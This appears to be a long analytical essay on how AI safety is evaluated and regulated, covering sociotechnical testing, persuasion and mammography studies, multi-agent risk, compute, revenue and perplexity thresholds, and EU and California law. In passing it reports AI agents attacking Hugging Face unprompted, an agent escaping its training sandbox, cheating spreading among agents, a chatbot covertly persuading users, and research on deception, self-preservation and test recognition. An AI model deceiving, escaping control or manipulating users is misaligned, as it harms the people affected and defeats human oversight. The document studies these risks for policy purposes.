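*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates the argument with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked page, which is not given to the model writing the email. A developer could make the model refuse such requests only by making it refuse requests for ordinary emails too.

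Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be placed where attacks arrive. They still support testing models to get early warning of what attackers can do, but they see no point in testing whether a model can be misused, because they think every model can be.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two positions are fairly close, and both leave open how many hazards are like phishing.

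Misuse that a model lacks the context to recognise is probably less common now than in 2024. In the phishing example, the model writes only an innocent-looking email, and a person does the rest. An agent that carries out the whole attack chooses the target, sends the email and uses the stolen password, so it has most of the context that the email-writing model lacked. A criminal can still lie to the agent, for instance by calling the attack an authorised test. But a developer has more reason to train such an agent to recognise and refuse an attack than to train a chatbot to be suspicious of deadlines in emails.

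### One application at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) turned the general argument into a testing scheme with three layers, each of which takes in more of the setting. The first, capability, covers what the system and its parts do when tested in isolation. The second, human interaction, covers effects on people who use the system or see its output. The third, systemic impact, covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

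An image generator that can produce fake news photographs shows what each layer adds. At the capability layer, testers can measure how often the generator depicts events that never happened and how realistic the pictures look. Neither measure is enough to predict harm. A picture of a cat scuba diving is false, but hardly anyone would believe it. Automatic realism scores also match people's impressions poorly.

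At the human interaction layer, researchers show the pictures to people and find out who believes them. Whether viewers believe a picture depends on what they already think, how far they trust the source and where they see it. Researchers can also use these studies to test whether a safeguard works. For example, labelling some pictures as fake may make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones.

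The third layer covers what happens once the pictures circulate. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. No test of the image generator could have shown whether newsrooms would check the picture before reporting it. Researchers at this layer might track public trust in the news over several years, or measure how much of what people see online is synthetic.

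Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to a different group. Developers know most about capabilities, companies that build products can watch how customers use them, and governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study wider effects. When they surveyed the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023, most were at the capability layer. They found few studies of people or institutions, and none of systems that produce video.

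This imbalance is understandable, because a developer can run an automated capability test in a few hours, while a study of public trust takes years and may never separate the effect of AI from other causes. But a quick test can give the wrong answer about danger, as recent research on political persuasion shows.

### Persuasion in a survey and in daily life

Language models are very persuasive in experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an experiment like this guarantees that the conversation takes place. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already separated two steps in persuasion: people must receive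 a message, and they must accept it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

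The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot measure, these effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On the full three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant.

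In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues found that both models substantially changed people's views on basic income. In ordinary use, though, the topic came up in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. It would have come up even less if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the service after five weeks.

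The rarity of the covert argument explains only part of the difference. Among people who did receive it, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert argument was also made in passing, which is a weak form of persuasion. The typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

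The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately afterwards. In a related test about social media, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks. A similar decline would still leave the open conversation far ahead. We know less about what a determined company could achieve, because Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's instructions mild and did not train it to persuade. But people in the covert group already found their chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a pushier version might have driven them away.

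The study shows that a capability test can greatly overstate how much persuasion people will meet in ordinary use. It does not show that covert persuasion is harmless, because a single point could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues want evaluators to measure how often persuasive content reaches users. They also see a use for tests that involve no users. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers change.

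### Radiologists working with AI

Breast screening is a more hopeful example of how setting matters. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes tests in which software and radiologists read the same mammograms. One program did better than 61 percent of 101 radiologists. Across several such studies, software did better than radiologists overall, but when researchers compared it with the original readings from real screening programmes, it did only about as well as the radiologists had, so its advantage seems to have depended partly on the test.

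A clinic cannot learn how to use the software from either comparison. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested one arrangement in Sweden's national programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and supported the radiologists' decisions as they read.

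The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the reading workload fell by 44.2 percent.

Some cancers found at screening would never have made the woman ill, so finding more is not automatically a benefit. A better sign is a fall in interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. If the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous, fewer should turn up later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial could show that AI support was no worse than two readers,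 but was less suited to showing that it was better. The panel also notes that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of all cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it.

MASAI therefore tested a combination of software, radiologists and a rule about who reads which mammograms, and a different combination could give a different result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram. AI support raised detection there by 13.8 percent, but there was no second reading for it to replace. The review calculates an average across three such studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

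Even MASAI leaves much of the third layer unresolved. Radiologists who read far fewer mammograms unaided might lose some of their skill over ten years, and a health service might use the time saved to see other patients or to employ fewer radiologists. Researchers could still answer the trial's main question because the software had one task and everyone agreed on what counted as a missed cancer. Researchers testing a general assistant would first have to choose one of its thousands of uses.

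### Models as a social technology

The studies of persuasion and screening treat AI as something that enters a social setting from outside. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further and argue that large models are themselves social arrangements. They think people debating AGI mistake these models for emerging minds. They compare the models instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know.

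Their clearest comparison is to a market price, which compresses a lot of information about who makes what, and at what cost, into one number that a buyer can act on without knowing the rest. A large model similarly compresses a huge body of human writing into a form that people can query and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the work of the people who rated the model's answers.

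Compression always loses information, and the loss can matter. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks had reduced the economy to a few main variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 financial crisis began. Models do best on situations that are common in their training data and worst on rare or new ones. Farrell and one of those colleagues, Shalizi, add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. People in unusual circumstances would then get the worst answers without knowing it.

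This view raises questions that model tests rarely cover, such as whether millions of people who consult the same few models will start to think alike, and who gets paid when a model replaces the writers it learned from. It also suggests that safeguards might come from social institutions. Societies made print safer through editors, peer review and libel law rather than by improving the printing press, and they eventually gave banks deposit insurance. Each of these safeguards took a long political effort.

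The claim that large models are not agents has held up less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that language models were no more agents than library catalogues were, and that greater scale would not change this. Since then, agents built on these models have completed tasks that take people days, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. These agents still depend on other software and on human writing, which Farrell and colleagues could cite in reply, but a system can depend on both and still pursue a goal.

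Much of their argument holds without this claim. A company makes plans and acts on them, and it is also a social institution. AI could similarly be both an agent and a social technology, and anyone evaluating it would then have to look for the dangers of both.

### Danger from many agents at once

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, combine the two ideas, arguing that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is AGI. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and give the example of a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. One agent receives the request and has a second find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first writes up the results.

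Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to buy cheaper, specialized AI agents, and software that sends each task to the right one, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks. Common standards already let agents from different companies communicate. There might be no clear moment when a network of such agents becomes AGI, and a better program for dividing up the work could suddenly make the network much more capable.

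A group can also do harm when no single member looks faulty. Economists have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by watching the market. If an agent hires another agent, which hires a third, it may be hard to establish who is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose agent markets with controlled connections to the outside world. Every agent would have a verified legal owner, and automatic brakes would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong. They admit a conflict, because the agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every connection is also a way for harm to get out.

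Events in 2026 support the warning about groups of agents more than the forecast of a patchwork AGI. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed both the July attack and the spread of cheating at Google DeepMind's simulated conference. But the agents in the July attack all belonged to OpenAI and were not cheap specialists trading in a market, as in the forecast.

Single agents have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best public models can now complete much longer ones. One agent can search for filings, read them and run the analysis, so the financial report no longer needs four agents.

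The definition is also loose. If a group counts as AGI because it can do what no member can, an ordinary company with good software comes close to qualifying. Tomašev and colleagues see this problem and allow human members only if the agents set the goals and assign narrow tasks. Whether or not such a network counts as AGI, someone has to test how agents behave together. Weidinger and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for such tests, because its second layer is about people.

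### How separate safety and ethics research are

Critics often blame the neglect of social setting on a split between two research communities. AI safety researchers tend to study loss of control and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics researchers tend to study bias, accountability and present harm to people. Some ethics researchers say talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

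*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the split between the two fields. The study used keyword lists to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, then examined who had written papers together. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, significantly more than chance would produce.

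The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as evidence that contact depends on a handful of people. That figure is less striking given that it was still 86 percent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Most research networks probably depend on a few well-connected people. A clearer sign of distance is that only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

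The two fields also overlap more in subject matter than the 83 percent suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations, so their study cannot show whether the two groups read each other's work. They also left out company reports and preprints, which are important in this field.

The critics therefore seem right that the two groups seldom work together, but the study does not show that they ignore each other's subjects. Even within Google DeepMind, the two kinds of work were not combined in one plan. Shah and colleagues' plan for AGI safety leaves out structural harms, although others at the company had proposed a layer of evaluation for wider effects two years earlier.

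### What each kind of test misses

Some hazards arise before any customer uses the system, which gives defenders of model testing a good reply to much of this. Korzekwa (2023) complained in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed rules fail to address the realities of creating powerful AI safely. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5's hostile actions both took place during tests, so a study of how the public used these models would have come too late.

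However, a laboratory is also a social setting. OpenAI's lapses in supervising the July tests were organisational failures that a test of the model would not have found. The claim that safety is a property of a system in use can therefore still be defended against this reply, provided that "use" includes training and testing. But the reply does rule out leaving the hard questions until after release.

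The other reply is that nobody can test a general model in every setting. Weidinger and colleagues agree. They suggest starting with imagined high-risk uses, following the steps a user might take, and then monitoring what people really do. They also describe a familiar dilemma, which is that developers learn more about a technology's effects from later tests, when the technology is harder to change. Small trials help only partly, because an effect on one hospital may disappear or grow when every hospital adopts the same system.

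| Kind of test | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Dangerous abilities, before release | Harm from ordinary abilities, and whether anyone meets or believes the output |
| People using the system | Deception, overreliance, poor teamwork | Rare disasters, slow changes, and agents acting with nobody present |
| Institutions and society | Effects on jobs, public trust and standards of care | Harm that someone has to prevent before release, and small effects with many causes |
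| Groups of agents | Collusion, and tricks that spread | Agents, tools and people that the tester left out |

Model tests, unlike the other kinds, can provide evidence that a model lacks an ability in any setting, including those that nobody has studied. If a model cannot find unknown flaws in software, even with good tools and expert help, it will not find them in a bank, a laboratory or anywhere else. This evidence holds only if the tests bring out everything the model can do, and new tools or cooperation with other agents may supply the missing ability.

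Tests of a model alone can rule out a danger by showing that the model lacks the ability to cause it. Once a model has that ability, its safety depends on who can use it, what it can access and who is watching. The more a model can do, the fewer dangers a developer can rule out through such tests, and the more the case for its safety has to come from studies of particular settings. These tests therefore offer the least reassurance about the kind of system that AGI developers aim to build.

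## What laws and safety rules use in place of AGI

Hardly any legislators use the concept of AGI to decide which developers to supervise. Regulators cannot first study every setting in which people might use a general model, so legislators start from something easier to establish, such as how much computing a company used or how much it earned. In the main laws, computing and revenue determine which companies have duties, dangerous capabilities determine when those companies must strengthen their safeguards, and the severity of possible harm determines which dangers the laws cover. The EU also regulates particular uses of AI, regardless of the model.

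### Generality and training compute

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating generality. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this threshold but only transcribes speech does not qualify, because it performs too few tasks.

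Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51 applies these extra duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models are therefore judged against other models rather than against people, and the threshold rises as the field advances.

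Because that standard is hard to apply, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP meets it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

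Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

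$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's, which is $10^{26}$ FLOP. The same model would presumably pose systemic risk under the EU's rules but would not be a "frontier model" under California's. The example is realistic, since Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B.

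Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because it is hard to hide completely when somebody has to buy or rent the chips. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities, and capable models can fall below a compute threshold.

A model's design can reduce the compute needed to train it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. DeepSeek then used this model to make R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

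Another is that training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer can reproduce today's abilities with a tenth of the compute in about two years. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

Models can also improve after training, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with different software. Its training compute stayed the same.

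A fixed threshold also covers more models over time that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the amendments it proposed to the AI Act in November 2025 left it unchanged. Compute is a reasonably good way to choose which models to examine more closely, provided that someone then examines them, but it would be a poor definition of danger.

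### Compute combined with revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

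A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, and accountants already know how to measure revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

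The change makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending on computing. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company that did this could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training without counting as "large" under either law. It would still have some duties in California once it trained a model above the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. The revenue test also uses the previous year's figures, so it can lag behind a company whose sales multiply in months.

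California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. This is a sensible precaution because compute and revenue thresholds are unlikely to last.

### Dangerous capabilities

SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they test for them. The law does not list these capabilities itself, so the most important thresholds are in company documents, which the law requires companies to follow.

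Such a threshold usually describes a harmful task and the kind of person the model could help carry it out. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. A "High" model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one, such as Astra in cybersecurity, also needs them during development.

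The three leading American developers also have thresholds for automated AI research, which concern the change that people most often fear from AGI.

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
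| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic (policy rewritten in February 2026) | Could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |

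These thresholds are much more specific than AGI, and a system could reach any of them while failing at law, cookery or spatial reasoning. But several depend on the pace of progress. Companies can observe a change in pace only after it has happened, and they have to decide what to measure. For example, Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress in autumn 2026 support different conclusions about whether it has crossed its acceleration threshold.

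The tests have their own problems. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of whether AI agents might escape human control. This is one of four systemic risks that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, tells developers to assess. The review covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

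Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the danger is small. Seven assessments of strategic deception pointed to a real problem but relied on artificial prompts. The two studies of self-copying contradicted each other. No study had high external validity, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities can, because a responsible tester will not let a model try to escape onto the real internet. The incidents of July 2026 accidentally provided some of this real-world evidence.

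The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and parts of it are already out of date. It found that the evidence weighed slightly against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their situation, but newer models recognise tests often enough to make the results unreliable. Capability tests also become too easy as models improve, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

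Companies that set their own capability thresholds can change them. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its 2026 rewrite separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify such changes, but does not prevent them. Capability thresholds still come closest to measuring what people fear, if someone other than the developer can check the result.

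### Use and sector

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that the EU treats as high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry, for example, covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A company that sells one must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and design it so that a person can oversee it. These duties apply whether the system is a large language model or a simple scoring program. This approach is close to what Mueller wants, and it covers harm from weak AI, which a compute threshold does not.

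The list depends on what the provider intends a system to be used for, and a general assistant has no single purpose. A manager might paste fifty job applications into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The Act partly covers this, because somebody who changes a general system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. But the manager may not know that, and an authority would have trouble finding out about the use. The Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, which gives companies a reason to understate what their products do. No list of uses covers what happens during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

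The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In its November 2025 package, the Commission proposed postponing them because companies and standards bodies were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The delay has little to do with how well that list is written, but it means Europe's rules for specific uses will arrive more than two years after its first duties for general-purpose models.

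### Severity of harm

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by its consequences. A frontier model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's control.

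Defining harm this way keeps the law focused on its purpose and avoids arguments about intelligence, since fifty deaths count the same however intelligent the machine was. But a company has to estimate in advance whether a disaster is foreseeable, and two honest experts can give very different estimates.

The definition also leaves out harm spread across many small incidents. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to ten thousand people, one at a time, would cause no single incident large enough to qualify. The EU's threshold for a "serious incident" is much lower, and one death is enough to meet it. That threshold covers more harm but usually applies after the harm has happened.

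Near misses are even harder to assess using thresholds for deaths and financial damage. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and the copied files were presumably worth well under $1 billion. Yet many safety researchers would take it more seriously than a costly software failure, because it showed that agents could organise an intrusion on their own. SB 53 partly allows for such cases by counting some deception of a developer as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deciding whether it does requires the kind of judgement that numerical thresholds seemed to make unnecessary.

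### Official texts that name AGI

AGI does appear in some official documents, mostly those that recommend research, spending or new institutions. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its report describes AGI both as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first description long before the second, so the programme would have no clear point at which to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same difficulty in comparing AGI with the bomb.

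In May 2025 an expert panel that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, a global observatory to watch for AGI, a certification system for safe AGI, and work on a treaty and a possible UN agency. An observatory could be useful without a precise line between AGI and other AI, since it could report on many signs at once, but a certification system would need one because somebody would have to decide which systems required a certificate.

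The US defence authorisation act for 2026 also names AGI, directing the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might lead to AGI. Like the other two texts, it assigns work to officials but places no duty on developers. The vague term does little harm here, because the committee can start work before anyone agrees on a definition of AGI.

The US government has changed the meaning of a related term, "superintelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that after those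 60 days, some agencies were still writing "AI" and the new term was still causing confusion. If the new term covers all AI, including spam filters, an American rule that used "superintelligence" in its older sense would need its own definition.

### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the older sense in its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

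Because this bar is so high, a system that clearly met it would leave less room for argument than one at the level of a median adult. The signatories also set conditions for lifting the ban rather than an end date, so it would automatically last longer if safety research went slowly.

A ban on developing something has to take effect before the thing exists. An inspector would need to predict from a training run whether the resulting system would outperform everyone, and no accepted method can do that. The ban therefore needs an earlier warning line, based on something that rises with general ability and that developers can measure during training, and OpenAI proposed such a line in November 2026.

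### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester records the probability it gave to the one that came next. Over a test text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token $x_i$ after reading the earlier ones. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss when testers apply it to a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

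*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from its ability to predict, and that engineers' other techniques mainly harness this ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, though he recognised that they would help competitors.

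overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematical model. The numbers are small partly because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

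Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. One such tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, would be a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. A week later Altman and Brockman backed the idea. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the sandbox meant to isolate it during training.

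A perplexity limit again restricts general ability, but it does not require a definition of AGI, so no one has to decide whether a model is as good as a person. It also accounts for improvements in training efficiency, which a compute limit misses. A model that reaches 0.76 with a tenth of the usual compute still scores 0.76.

### How fast pretraining loss is falling

A limit would matter sooner if progress continued at its recent pace. METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration comes from two straight lines that Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted to OpenAI's scores for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would need about three years to lower it from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 at the earlier rate, and four and a half to six months at the later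 rate.

That forecast is unreliable because the steep line is based on a few models from less than a year. gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A larger training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI could have completed at least one before GPT-6.2 Astra. On this account, the company was catching up, and progress should slow once it has worked through the backlog.

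The earlier flat period fits gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A slow start makes any later improvement look steeper. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Other companies' figures would help distinguish these explanations. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve, which also falls over time.

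The acceleration illustrates a difficulty with thresholds based on pace. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement requires a fivefold increase across a whole generation of models, including everything they learn after pretraining, and requires AI to have caused it. A sevenfold increase is larger, but OpenAI's scores cannot establish that it applies to a whole generation or that AI caused it.

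### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity does not reflect the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Letting a model reason at length before answering does not lower its perplexity either. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could have built nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2, including all the early reasoning models.

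According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that developers would respond to a cap by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and by using the wait to find better training methods. They could then move very quickly when the limit loosened.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of the gap using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar when perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text. If it holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it transfers neatly, and the percentage could be higher under a cap, because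 companies would move researchers and chips to whatever the cap did not cover.

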